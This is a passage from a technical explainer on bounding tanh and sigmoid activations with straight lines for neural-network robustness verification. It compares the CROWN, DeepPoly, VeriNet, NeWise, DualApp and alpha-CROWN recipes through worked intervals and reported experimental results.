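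For l < 0, some tangent points pass the check and others fail. The height T(l) increases as d moves right, since its derivative with respect to d is s′(d)·(l − d), the product of two negative numbers. At d = 0 the tangent is the line z, which at l is below tanh(l), so the check fails. At d = u it passes exactly when s(u) ≤ k. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) uses the check at u to separate its cases, and it is the chord test again: the tangent at u is valid whenever the chord is not. Somewhere between 0 and u there is therefore one limiting tangent point d at which the line passes exactly through the left endpoint, where

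(tanh d − tanh l) / (d − l) = 1 − tanh² d

The valid upper tangent points run from this d to u. By symmetry, the valid lower tangent points run from l to a limiting point left of zero, where the tangent passes through the right endpoint.

The limiting point for the upper line depends only on l. It is about 0.244 for l = −0.5, 0.458 for l = −1 and 0.770 for l = −2. The right endpoint u determines only whether the interval reaches that point. For example, on an interval that starts at −2, the chord is a valid upper line as long as u is at most 0.770. A program can therefore tabulate the limiting points in advance. If l falls between two entries, the program should use the more negative one, because a line valid on an interval is also valid on any part of it. The lines 0.82z ± 0.06 that enclosed tanh on [−1, 1] in the toy network are the two limiting tangents, 0.816z ± 0.055, rounded outwards.

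The limiting tangents also appear in the tightest convex region around the curve. For tanh, Salman and colleagues describe the region's boundary as two straight segments joined to parts of the curve. The upper boundary follows the limiting tangent from the left endpoint to d and then the curve from d to u. A single line cannot follow this bent boundary, so it must be looser somewhere. Several lines on each side would fit better, but back-substitution would then require choosing among them at every neuron. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) keep one line on each side because, with two lower lines per neuron, a weighted sum with p positive coefficients has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds.

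### Computing the limiting tangent

The equation for d has no closed-form solution, but bisection solves it. The search starts with the bracket from 0 to u, where the tangent at 0 fails the check and the tangent at u passes. Each step tests the tangent at the middle of the bracket. The midpoint becomes the new right end if its tangent passes and the new left end if it fails. For l = −1 and u = 2, six steps narrow the bracket from [0, 2] to [0.4375, 0.46875], and twenty steps narrow it to a width of about two millionths around 0.4583.

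The program must then stop at the safe end of the bracket, and which end is safe depends on how it writes the line. If it returns a true tangent, through the point (d, tanh d), it should take the right end, where the tangent has passed the check. The line then runs slightly above the left endpoint. But Zhang and colleagues, in CROWN, and Wu and Zhang write the line through the left endpoint instead:

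tanh(l) + s(d)·(z − l)

Here a slope that is slightly too small makes the line cut through the curve, so the program should use the left end of the bracket, where s is larger. With d = 0.46875 in this formula, the line is unsound because its height at z = 0.46875 is 0.426, below the tanh value of 0.437. With d = 0.4375, the line is above the curve on the whole interval.

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, avoid bisection in their verifier, VeriNet. They begin at z₀ = u and repeatedly move to the point, right of zero, where the curve has the same slope as the line from the left endpoint to the current point:

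zᵢ = artanh √(1 − (tanh zᵢ₋₁ − tanh l)/(zᵢ₋₁ − l))

On [−1, 2] this produces 2, 0.778, 0.489, 0.459 and 0.458. Every value is a valid tangent point, so the program can stop at any step. The values are valid because a line from the left endpoint to a point on the curve is steepest when that point is the limiting one. The line to any other zᵢ₋₁ has a smaller slope, and the curve has that smaller slope only to the right of the limiting point. The sequence converges quickly because a small error in position barely changes the line's slope near its maximum, so each step roughly squares the remaining error.

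These arguments assume exact arithmetic. On a very short interval, the chord slope k is a quotient of two tiny differences, and rounding can make most of its digits wrong. Singh and colleagues report that when the perturbation is small, a computed chord often cuts the curve before reaching u. Their verifier, DeepPoly, detects this and falls back to two horizontal lines, at tanh(l) rounded down and tanh(u) rounded up. Since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, these lines are at most u − l apart, ignoring rounding. DeepPoly also stores each coefficient as a small interval with its ends rounded outwards. An earlier tool, DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, already supported tanh and was sound under floating-point arithmetic. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that their verifier, VeriNet, isn't, but say they knew of no published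 case in which this had mattered for robustness.

Saturated neurons cause another numerical problem because CROWN writes a line as α(z + β), and finding β requires dividing by the slope α. At z = 10, the slope of tanh is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so β is over a hundred million. Zhang and colleagues advise computing the intercept αβ directly as tanh(d) − αd.

### The recipes

CROWN chooses its lines by the signs of l and u.

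- If l ≥ 0, the upper line is the tangent at any point of [l, u] and the lower line is the chord.
- If u ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at any point of [l, u].
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line is the limiting tangent through the left endpoint and the lower line is the limiting tangent through the right endpoint.

In the last case the limiting point may lie outside the interval. The tangent is then still sound, but Zhang and colleagues allow the tighter chord in its place. The upper tangent's limiting point lies at or beyond u exactly when k ≤ s(u), so this option requires the slope test again. The extra work was modest in their experiments, where networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan took about 20% longer to certify than ReLU networks.

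Eiras and colleagues reuse these lines for networks that solve physical equations. They also need lines around the derivative of tanh, the bell-shaped function s(z). The curve of s(z) changes from convex to concave at about −0.658 and back at about 0.658. On an interval that contains only the first of these points, it changes from convex to concave, as tanh does at zero, so the tangents through the endpoints are valid bounds again.

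DeepPoly needs no search. It takes the smaller endpoint slope, r = min(s(l), s(u)), and applies two rules.

- The upper line is the chord if u ≤ 0, and otherwise tanh(u) + r·(z − u).
- The lower line is the chord if l > 0, and otherwise tanh(l) + r·(z − l).

The lines of slope r are sound because the slope of tanh is at least r everywhere on the interval. As z moves right from l, the curve climbs at least as fast as a line of slope r that starts from the same point, so the line stays below the curve. The same argument, moving left from u, shows that the upper line stays above it. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ gives its two lines equal slopes and that DeepPoly does not require this. For tanh, however, DeepPoly's lines are parallel whenever the interval straddles zero, because both then have slope r.

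VeriNet chooses the upper line with the least area between it and the curve.

- If k ≤ s(u), use the chord.
- Otherwise, try the tangent at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2, and use it if its height at l is at least tanh(l).
- If that fails, use the limiting tangent from the iteration above.

The lower line follows by reflection. Henriksen and Lomuscio find the midpoint by differentiating the area. A shorter argument uses the fact that the area under a straight line over [l, u] is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint m. An upper line cannot be below tanh(m) there, and the tangent at m has exactly that height, so it minimizes the area when it is valid. If it is not valid, the line's height at m grows as the tangent point moves further right, so the best choice is the first valid tangent point, which is the limiting point.

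DeepCert, the tool by Wu and Zhang, uses parallel lines where it can. In cases 1 and 2 it pairs the chord with the tangent of the same slope k. The tangent point has a closed form:

d = artanh √(1 − k) for an upper line, and −artanh √(1 − k) for a lower one

This is sound because the tangent is parallel to a chord that already bounds the curve on the other side. In case 2, for instance, the chord is below the curve, so a parallel line that touches the curve from above is at or above the chord and therefore passes the check at the left endpoint. In case 3, DeepCert uses both limiting tangents, as CROWN does.

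NeWise comes from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*. Its lines never leave the range of the neuron's actual outputs, from tanh(l) to tanh(u). The upper line must therefore pass through the right endpoint and the lower line through the left one, and among such lines NeWise takes those with the least area. The paper sets this out in the three cases, which reduce to two formulas:

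upper line: tanh(u) + min(k, s(u))·(z − u)

lower line: tanh(l) + min(k, s(l))·(z − l)

In each formula, the minimum is either k, which gives the chord, or the endpoint slope, which gives the tangent at that endpoint. A steeper upper line through the right endpoint would fall below the curve either just left of u or at l. NeWise's lines are at least as tight as DeepPoly's throughout the interval. Both upper lines pass through the right endpoint, and DeepPoly's is never steeper, so it is at least as high everywhere to the left. Similarly, DeepPoly's lower line is never above NeWise's.

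The paper also contains an algorithm that searches over tangent points. When the chord is the upper line, its pseudo-code allows the lower tangent point to be anywhere in [l, u], which is correct only if u ≤ 0. On [−3, 0.5], for example, the tangent at 0.3 is not a lower line because it reaches 0.474 at the right endpoint, where tanh is 0.462. A program has to end the range at the limiting point, which is about −0.244 in this example.

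The same interval separates the recipes well. Apart from DeepPoly, all of them can take the chord as the upper line. Their lower lines differ:

| Recipe | Lower line at −3 (tanh = −0.995) | Lower line at 0.5 (tanh = 0.462) | Area between line and curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | −2.84 | 0.462 | 1.97 |
| DeepCert | −1.59 | −0.137 | 0.84 |
| VeriNet | −1.34 | −0.358 | 0.78 |
| NeWise and DeepPoly | −0.995 | −0.961 | 1.23 |

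CROWN's line meets the curve at the right endpoint, but this makes it steep, so it ends far below the curve on the left. Wu and Zhang identify such intervals, which straddle zero but still have a valid chord, as the main place where their lines improve on CROWN's. DeepPoly's upper line is also loose here because it is almost flat. At z = −3 its height is 0.428, while the chord meets the curve at −0.995.

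### The interval [−1, 2]

On [−1, 2], tanh rises from −0.762 to 0.964, so the chord slope is 1.726/3, or about 0.575. The endpoint slopes are 1 − 0.762² ≈ 0.420 and 1 − 0.964² ≈ 0.071. Both are below 0.575, so this is case 3 and neither line can be the chord.

The limiting upper tangent touches the curve at 0.458, where the slope is 0.816, and valid upper tangent points run from there to 2. The limiting lower tangent touches at −0.770, where the slope is 0.582, and valid lower tangent points run from −1 to −0.770. The midpoint, 0.5, is just inside the upper range, so VeriNet uses the tangent there as its upper line. It cannot use it as a lower line, so it falls back to the limiting tangent on that side. The recipes give the following lines:

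| Recipe | Upper line | Lower line | Upper line at 2 | Lower line at −1 | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN and DeepCert | 0.816z + 0.055 | 0.582z − 0.199 | 1.687 | −0.781 | 1.113 |
| VeriNet | 0.786z + 0.069 | 0.582z − 0.199 | 1.642 | −0.781 | 1.111 |
| NeWise | 0.071z + 0.823 | 0.420z − 0.342 | 0.964 | −0.762 | 2.969 |
| DeepPoly | 0.071z + 0.823 | 0.071z − 0.691 | 0.964 | −0.762 | 4.541 |

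The coefficients are rounded to the nearest third decimal, so a program that copied them would have to move the intercepts outwards slightly.

VeriNet's upper line encloses the least area, but only 0.002 less than the limiting tangent. Both lines follow the curve closely on the left and overshoot it on the right. At z = 2, VeriNet's line reaches 1.642, while tanh is 0.964 and never reaches 1. The tangent at 2 stays at or below 0.964 between −1 and 2, but it is loose on the left. At z = −1 its height is 0.752, about 1.51 above the curve. DeepPoly's pair of lines encloses an area of 4.54, not much less than the 5.18 between horizontal lines at tanh(−1) and tanh(2).

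Restricting each bound to a single straight line loosens the upper bound much more than the lower one. The convex region that Salman and colleagues describe has an area of about 0.704 on this interval, with 0.090 above the curve and 0.615 below it. The best single lower line leaves an area of 0.616 below the curve, almost the same as the convex region leaves there. The best single upper line leaves 0.495 above the curve, more than five times the minimum for a convex region, because it cannot bend where the curve flattens. The pair with the smallest area is not always best inside a network, however, since *Fastened CROWN* reports that tighter lines sometimes produce looser final bounds.

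### Synthesizing the lines automatically

All these recipes require a person to work out where tanh is convex and concave. Paulsen and Wang's *LinSyn* needs only the definition of the activation function. It constructs an upper line c₁z + c₂ in three steps.

1. Sample the function at evenly spaced points and use linear programming to find the line with the least area under it that is at or above every sample. The area is c₁(u² − l²)/2 + c₂(u − l), which is linear in c₁ and c₂, so this is an ordinary linear program.
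2. Between the samples the line may dip below the curve. Estimate the largest violation with a local numerical search, and raise the line by that amount plus a small safety margin.
3. Ask the solver dReal to prove that no violation remains. It divides the interval into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to rule out a violation on each. If the proof fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

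The same method works on [−1, 2]. With samples at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the linear program returns the line 0.762z. The curve rises above this line by at most about 0.082, near z = 0.53, so the second step raises the line to 0.762z + 0.082. The area between the raised line and the curve is 0.496, compared with 0.495 for the best possible line, even though the program used only four samples. Only the third step guarantees soundness, because the local search in the second step could miss the point where the curve is furthest above the line.

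The method is most useful for functions that nobody has analysed by hand. GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies its input by a term containing the tanh of a cubic polynomial. The verification library AutoLiRPA bounds such a function one operation at a time, losing precision at each. On a four-layer convolutional network with GELU, trained on MNIST, Paulsen and Wang certified 72% of the test inputs, while AutoLiRPA certified 1%. On an LSTM with the standard sigmoid and tanh, their method certified 91% in 1,074 seconds, while AutoLiRPA certified 93% in 37 seconds. Paulsen and Wang explain that the two factors in an LSTM's products depend on different variables, so bounding them separately loses little precision.

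## Which of the valid lines is the tightest?

CROWN, VeriNet, DeepCert, NeWise and DeepPoly can choose different lines on the same interval because "tight" has several meanings. One upper line is clearly tighter than another if it is lower at every point of the interval. But any two valid upper tangents cross somewhere, so each is lower on one side of the crossing, and a verifier needs some other way to choose between them. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, list three further definitions:

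- VeriNet minimizes the area between the line and the curve.
- NeWise keeps the line within the neuron's output range.
- A network-wise definition ignores the individual curve and asks which lines give the best bound at the network's output.

Under the first two definitions, a line's tightness depends only on its height at a single point. The upper line with the least area has the lowest possible height at the midpoint of the interval, while NeWise's has the lowest possible height at the right endpoint.

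The final bound also depends on each line's height at a single point, but usually a different one. Take a network with one hidden layer and the margin a₁σ(z₁) + … + aₙσ(zₙ) + c, where σ is tanh or sigmoid. Back-substitution replaces each σ(zⱼ) with a line gⱼ(zⱼ) and finds the input x* at which the resulting linear bound is smallest. The bound is therefore

a₁g₁(z₁*) + … + aₙgₙ(zₙ*) + c

where zⱼ* is neuron j's pre-activation at x*. That point may be the middle of the interval, an end of it, or anywhere else, and it depends on the weights of the whole network.

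### A two-input example

In the paper that introduced NeWise, Zhang and colleagues give a small sigmoid network on which the least-area lines fail and looser-looking ones succeed. It has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The margin reduces to

7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁)

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The lines with the least area there are 0.204z + 0.527 above the curve and 0.204z + 0.472 below it. For a lower bound on the margin, σ(z₂) takes the lower line and σ(z₁) the upper one:

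7(0.204z₂ + 0.472) − (0.204z₁ + 0.527) = 1.224x₁ − 1.632x₂ + 2.777

The smallest value is −0.079, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, so the proof fails. Interval arithmetic also fails on this network, but its lower bound of about −0.046 is slightly better.

The tangents at the two endpoints enclose far more area, yet they prove the property. Zhang and colleagues then optimize the lines for this margin and get a better bound still. All three choices have their worst input at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −2, so only two heights matter:

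| Lines | Lower line for σ(z₂), at −2 | Upper line for σ(z₁), at 0 | Reported range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | 0.065 | 0.527 | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Tangents at the endpoints | 0.119 | 0.671 | [0.177, 5.817] |
| Optimized | 0.119 | 0.527 | [0.307, 5.693] |
| The curve itself | 0.119 | 0.500 | [0.334, 5.666] |

The lower bound is seven times the first height minus the second. (Rounded coefficients appear to have shifted the reported figures slightly; the unrounded endpoint tangents give 0.164 instead of 0.177.) At the worst input, z₂ is at the end of its interval, where the endpoint tangent is exact, and z₁ is at the middle of its interval, where the least-area line is best. The optimized solution therefore uses the endpoint tangent for z₂ and the least-area line for z₁. A rule based only on the interval could not find this combination, because the two neurons have the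 same interval.

Because sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, the example also works for tanh, with the margin 3 + 3.5·tanh(z₂/2) − 0.5·tanh(z₁/2). Zhang and colleagues add a counterexample with arctan, in which two sets of lines differ only in their lower lines. The lower lines closer to the curve give a wider output range, [−2.614, −1.572], than those further away, which give [−2.496, −1.572].

### The tightest lines for a whole network

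Zhang and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a better bound on any output. For every output, the minimum of its linear lower bound over the input region must be at least as high as under any other choice, and the maximum of its linear upper bound must be at least as low. Any property that can be proved with other lines can therefore be proved with the tightest ones. If another choice puts the correct class's lower bound above a rival's upper bound, the tightest choice does too.

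The same choice of lines may not give the tightest bound for every score. The bound on one score may be tightest when a neuron's lower line is close to the curve at −2, and the bound on another when that line is close at 0, but a single line cannot be best at both. Zhang and colleagues' optimization avoids this conflict by treating each score separately.

With one hidden layer, this optimization is convex, so a local search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The input box fixes the pre-activation intervals. If two upper lines are valid on an interval, their average is too, so the valid choices form a convex set. For any fixed input, the bound is linear in the slopes and intercepts. Its minimum over all inputs is therefore concave in them, and maximizing a concave function over a convex set is a convex problem.

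Zhang and colleagues search for the optimum by taking gradient steps on the tangent points. On a tanh network for MNIST with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this raised the average certified radius to 0.0241, from 0.0199 with VeriNet's lines and 0.0197 with DeepCert's. The search took about 0.3 seconds per image, ten times as long as the fixed rules.

A second hidden layer makes choosing the best lines a non-convex problem, for two reasons. First, back-substitution multiplies the slopes of the second layer by those of the first, and a product of two variables is neither convex nor concave. Second, the first layer's lines determine the second layer's intervals, and so which lines are valid there. Averaging two valid sets of lines for the whole network can therefore produce a line that is invalid on its new interval. Zhang and colleagues report that *Fastened CROWN* proves that even finding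 the best lines for one neuron at a time is a non-convex problem.

### Networks with non-negative weights

NeWise's lines are provably the network-wise tightest for one class of deep networks. In these networks, all the first-layer weights attached to any given input have the same sign, and no weight in any later layer is negative.

Under these conditions, raising an input moves every neuron in the network in the same direction, so one corner of the input box puts every neuron at its minimum and the opposite corner puts every neuron at its maximum. NeWise's lower line meets the curve at the left end of the interval, so it is exact at the minimizing corner for every neuron in the first layer. The lower ends of the second layer's intervals are then exact too, and so on up to the output. No other valid lower line can do better, because it must be at or below the curve at the left endpoint. When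 Zhang and colleagues make the negative weights in their two-input example positive, NeWise's lines give [1.430, 10.570], the same range as the optimized lines.

The theorem has limited use. In a network of this kind, interval arithmetic and evaluating the two corners both give the exact range of every score. The theorem also covers only individual scores, whereas a verifier should bound the difference between them. Subtracting a rival class's weights from the correct class's usually produces negative coefficients, even if the network has no negative weights.

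For example, let the inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and let the two scores be tanh(x₁ + x₂) + 1.2 and tanh(x₁), so that no weight is negative. The margin, which is the first score minus the second, has a true minimum of 0.28. If the verifier back-substitutes the margin as one quantity, NeWise's lines give a lower bound of −0.38, while CROWN's limiting tangents give 0.13 and prove that the first score is always higher. Bounding the two scores separately gives −0.53 at best.

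On 30 tanh networks trained with non-negative weights, NeWise certified larger average radii than DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier, an older tool that builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint. The largest gains were on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. NeWise's average radius there was 0.0032, compared with 0.0013 for VeriNet, 0.0012 for DeepCert and 0.0010 for RobustVerifier, and its gain over RobustVerifier was 208%. On some convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the gain was about 1%.

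The 251% in the abstract is the increase in the standard deviation of the radius across images, not in the radius itself. Restricting the weights may also limit what a network can learn. The networks in this experiment reached around 90% accuracy on MNIST but only around 40% on CIFAR-10.

### Fixed recipes on ordinary networks

Without the restriction on weights, no recipe is best on every network. Zhang and colleagues compared VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks, using 100 random images for each. VeriNet had the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but the two never differed by more than about 3%. RobustVerifier had the smallest on all 20. The recipe with the larger final radius also tended to have narrower pre-activation intervals at each layer.

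Of the same 20 networks, 11 were convolutional, and NeWise had larger average radii than the other recipes on all of them. On all nine fully connected networks, its average radii were 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because their neurons share weights, but they did not test this explanation.

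NeWise performs even worse on fully connected tanh networks. Xue and colleagues tested the same methods on 11 such networks, each with three hidden layers, and NeWise's average radius was 10% to 32% smaller than VeriNet's. On MNIST the gap grew from 15% with 50 neurons per layer to 30% with 700.

The formula for the final bound suggests a reason. NeWise's lines are best when the worst input drives every neuron to the end of its interval. In a wide network with weights of both signs, one input can do this for only a few neurons at once, and most of the others stay nearer the middle, where the least-area line is better.

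Shi and colleagues provide a comparison in which the lines differ but the propagation method is the same. DeepPoly and CROWN both use back-substitution and are generally considered equivalent on ReLU networks, but they enclose tanh differently. On four tanh networks for MNIST, with 100 test images each, the numbers of verified images were as follows:

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Plain CROWN | Upper limit from PGD |
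|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 100 neurons | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 94 |
| Six layers of 200 neurons | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 97 |
| Nine layers of 100 neurons | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 96 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 98 |

Changing only the lines can therefore more than double or triple the number of proofs, and the better choice differs between networks. Judged by area, DeepPoly should always verify fewer images than CROWN, because its lines enclose four times as much area on [−1, 2]. It did verify fewer on all four sigmoid networks in the same comparison, with 30, 43, 38 and 30 images against CROWN's 53, 63, 49 and 65.

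We can't tell from this experiment why DeepPoly does better on the two six-layer tanh networks, because depth, width, architecture and ε all vary among only four networks. Shi and colleagues also took DeepPoly's counts from an earlier paper instead of rerunning DeepPoly, so differences in software may contribute.

### Placing the lines by an estimate of the true range

Beyond the first layer, the proven pre-activation interval is usually wider than the range of values the neuron actually takes, so a line fitted to that interval may be close to the curve at values that never occur. Xue and colleagues try to improve on the fixed recipes by also computing an inner estimate of the range, made up of values the neuron is known to reach. Their tool, DualApp, uses the inner estimate to place the line and the proven interval to check that the line is valid.

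DualApp has two ways to obtain the inner estimate. One runs 1,000 random pictures from the input box through the network and records the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron. The other computes the gradient of each neuron's pre-activation at the original picture and shifts every pixel by 0.45ε, once in the direction that raises the pre-activation and once in the direction that lowers it.

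Where the chord is valid, DualApp uses it. Where an upper tangent is needed, DualApp places the tangent point at the upper end of the inner estimate. If the resulting line is not valid on the whole proven interval, it uses the limiting tangent instead. Lower lines mirror this rule. A poor estimate can thus loosen the bound but cannot make it unsound. (One of the paper's formulas draws the fallback tangent through the left end of the inner estimate. A program must use the left end of the proven interval, or the line can cut through the curve.)

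Suppose the proven interval is [−1, 2] and the inner estimate is [−0.4, 1.2]. The tangent at 1.2 is a valid upper line. At the right endpoint it reaches 1.08, compared with 1.64 for VeriNet's line, and at the left endpoint it is at 0.16, compared with 0.75 for NeWise's. The tangent at −0.4 is not a valid lower line, because lower tangents are valid only at points up to −0.770, so DualApp uses the tangent at −0.770 instead.

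DualApp had the largest average radius on all 16 tanh networks that Xue and colleagues tested. The gains were 2% to 48% over NeWise but only 0.4% to 5.6% over VeriNet. Its gain over the best fixed recipe for each network was at most 3.4%. One of the 16 rows, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, repeats the radii in the sigmoid table exactly and may be a copying error. Sampling also makes DualApp slower. On an MNIST network with three layers of 700 neurons, it needed about 50 seconds per image, while the fixed recipes needed about 12.

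The result on one sigmoid network is doubtful. For an eight-layer convolutional network on MNIST, Xue and colleagues report an average radius of 0.114 for DualApp and 0.096 for NeWise. Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.119 for NeWise on what appears to be the same network, since the figures for the other three recipes agree. If the earlier value is right, NeWise does better than DualApp on this network.

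Xue and colleagues also compared DualApp with α,β-CROWN and ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly, by the share of images each verified at a fixed ε. Across 24 sigmoid and tanh networks, DualApp verified more images in most cases, with the largest relative gains at large ε. Each test used 100 images, so the largest gain, 5,600% over ERAN on a tanh network, means that DualApp verified 57 images and ERAN verified one. These comparisons predate Shi and colleagues' version of α,β-CROWN, which can split tanh neurons.

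It is unclear whether DualApp works by estimating the true range well. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the most extreme of 1,000 random pictures will typically take its pre-activation only about 7% of the way from the centre of its range to the end. The gradient method gets further, and it certified larger radii than sampling on all 16 sigmoid networks in a separate comparison. But when Xue and colleagues varied its step length from 0.05ε to ε, the best results came at around 0.45ε. For a nearly linear neuron, a full step of ε would reach the end of the true range, while a step of 0.45ε would cover less than half the distance. So the best tangent points seem to be well inside the true range, which would make sense if the worst input leaves most neurons away from their extremes.

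### Searching for a placement rule

Another approach is to try many placement rules on the verification problem itself and keep the one with the best final bound. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a rule with two settings, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For each upper tangent, the program starts with the tangent point at s and multiplies it by ψ until the tangent is valid. With s = 0.3 and ψ = 1.5, for example, a tanh neuron with l = −0.5 gets the tangent point 0.3, one with l = −1 gets 0.675 and one with l = −2 gets 1.01. Lower tangents use a mirrored search.

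All neurons share one pair of settings, and the search runs separately for each image. An optimizer called SMAC proposes a pair, the verifier uses the resulting lines to compute a lower bound on the margin, and SMAC uses the results so far to choose the next pair. After 150 trials, the program keeps the pair that gave the highest bound. That bound is valid because the program checks every line in every trial.

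König and colleagues tested the method on three sigmoid networks and one tanh network, each with 100 images and four values of ε. Their baseline was CROWN. On the tanh network, a convolutional one for CIFAR-10, the results were:

| ε | Average lower bound, CROWN | Average lower bound, after search | Images certified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0313 | −65.8 | −55.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.0157 | −44.5 | −33.7 | 0 → 0 |
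| 0.0078 | −10.8 | −9.3 | 2 → 2 |
| 0.0039 | −2.30 | −2.26 | 15 → 16 |

The search improved the average bound at every ε but led to only one additional proof, because most of the bounds started far below zero. Across all four networks, the number of certified cases rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. König and colleagues report an average improvement of 25% in the lower bound, but they divide each gain by the new bound. The average improvement relative to the baseline is about 15%.

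The baseline for the sigmoid networks already optimized the slopes to some extent, but the tanh baseline did not, so the tanh results show only an advantage over CROWN's fixed rule for choosing lines. The search is also coarse, because it sets each neuron's tangent points using only that neuron's interval and two shared settings. Two neurons with the same interval therefore always get the same tangent points, however many trials the search runs. In the two-input example, the best lines for two such neurons had different tangent points.

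## Can the lines be tuned to the property being proved?

König and colleagues' search sets only two numbers for a whole network because trial and error cannot handle many more. A network with six layers of 500 tanh neurons has 3,000 neurons and up to 6,000 lines whose slopes can be chosen. Gradient methods can adjust that many slopes at once, since one extra pass through the computation gives the derivative of the final bound with respect to every slope. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks based on this idea. Later papers call the method α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slopes.

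1. Choose starting slopes by a fixed rule and compute the bound by back-substitution.
2. Compute the derivative of the bound with respect to each slope.
3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves its permitted range, move it back to the nearest end of the range.
4. Recompute the bound and repeat.

Any choice of permitted slopes gives lines that enclose the curves, so the bound is sound at every step. The program can stop whenever the bound becomes positive or time runs out, and keep the best value so far. Stopping early can cost a proof but cannot produce a false one. Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that the search finds the best slopes, because the problem is not convex. (Their formula for the lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes where it should have a maximum.)

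### What the gradient does to a tangent

The upper tangent at d has slope m = 1 − tanh²(d) and intercept b = tanh(d) − m·d. Let z* be the neuron's pre-activation at the input where the linear bound is worst. The height of the line there is m·z* + b, and its derivative with respect to m is z* − d. If d is left of z*, a smaller slope lowers the line at z* and moves d to the right. If d is right of z*, a larger slope lowers the line at z* and moves d to the left. In both cases, gradient descent on the height moves d towards z*, where the tangent would have no error.

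In the toy network, whose margin is tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) + 1, both pre-activations range over [−1, 1]. By symmetry, we can give both lines the same slope m, with tangent points at −d for the first neuron and d for the second. The lower bound on the margin is 1 − m − 2b, and its derivative with respect to m is 2d − 1.

Suppose the search starts from the tangents at the endpoints, so d = 1 and m = 0.420. The bound is −0.103, so the proof fails. The derivative of the bound with respect to m is 1, so a step of 0.3 times the derivative raises m to 0.720. The bound is now 0.070, which is enough to prove the property. A second step gives m = 0.773 and a bound of 0.0755. The search converges to d = 0.5 and m = 0.786, where the bound equals the true minimum of the margin, 0.0758.

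The tuned bound is exact here because both tangents can touch their curves at the worst input. This is rarely possible in a larger network, because some values of z* fall where no valid tangent touches the curve, and the worst input moves as the slopes change.

In networks with more than one hidden layer, the slopes in early layers also affect the pre-activation intervals of later layers, so a gradient step can narrow those intervals and allow tighter lines. A linear programming solver cannot do this because it needs the intervals fixed in advance, and treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. For ReLU networks with fixed intervals, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that allows two lower lines per neuron. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than the bound from the linear program built on the original intervals.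 Rebuilding the program on the tuned intervals gives only a slightly better bound than the tuned slopes do. They report that the gradient search, which runs on a graphics processor, can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

### The permitted slopes

For ReLU, step 3 is simple. Only the lower line αz has a free slope. For every neuron whose interval straddles zero, α can be anything from 0 to 1, and the line's intercept is always zero.

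Tanh has no such universal range. The useful slopes depend on the interval, and they differ between the upper and lower lines:

| Pre-activation interval | Slope of the upper line | Slope of the lower line |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.786 to 0.943 | 0.786 to 0.943 |
| [−1, 2] | 0.071 to 0.816 | 0.420 to 0.582 |
| [−3, 0.5] | 0.416 (chord) | 0.010 to 0.943 |
| [3, 4] | 0.0013 to 0.0099 | 0.0043 (chord) |

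Each range runs from the slope at one endpoint to the slope of the limiting tangent, or to the slope at the other endpoint if the interval does not straddle zero. The intervals change during the search, so the ranges must be recomputed. The intercept must change with the slope, or the line will cross the curve.

*Fastened CROWN* avoided part of this difficulty a year before α-CROWN by tuning the tangent point, which determines both the slope and the intercept. It also lets each neuron in a later layer have its own set of lines for the earlier layers, so a first-layer neuron may have different upper lines in the bounds for two later neurons.

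In most of its experiments, tuning helped sigmoid networks more than ReLU networks of the same shape. On networks with 12 layers of 20 neurons that diagnose faults in electric motors, the average certified radius rose by 93% for sigmoid, from 0.0782 to 0.1510, and by 25% for ReLU. On CIFAR-10 networks with eight layers of 2,048 neurons, it rose by 38% for sigmoid and 9% for ReLU. The exception was MNIST networks with 20 layers of 20 neurons, where sigmoid gained 27% to 29% and ReLU 30% to 35%, depending on how the perturbation was measured. One likely reason sigmoid usually gained more is that a sigmoid or tanh neuron always has at least one line with a free slope and often two, while a ReLU neuron has at most one, and none if its interval does not straddle zero.

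The paper also tried a linear program with up to three fixed lines on each side of every sigmoid curve, placed without regard to the output. On the 12-layer sigmoid network, this gave a radius of only 0.1081, smaller than the radius from tuning a single pair of lines, and took 153 seconds per image instead of 9.

*Fastened CROWN* tuned lines for tanh networks in 2019, but the CROWN implementation still lacked slope tuning for tanh when König and colleagues used it in 2024. By 2026, Kern and colleagues could run α-CROWN with tuning on a tanh network.

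### An explicit formula for the intercept

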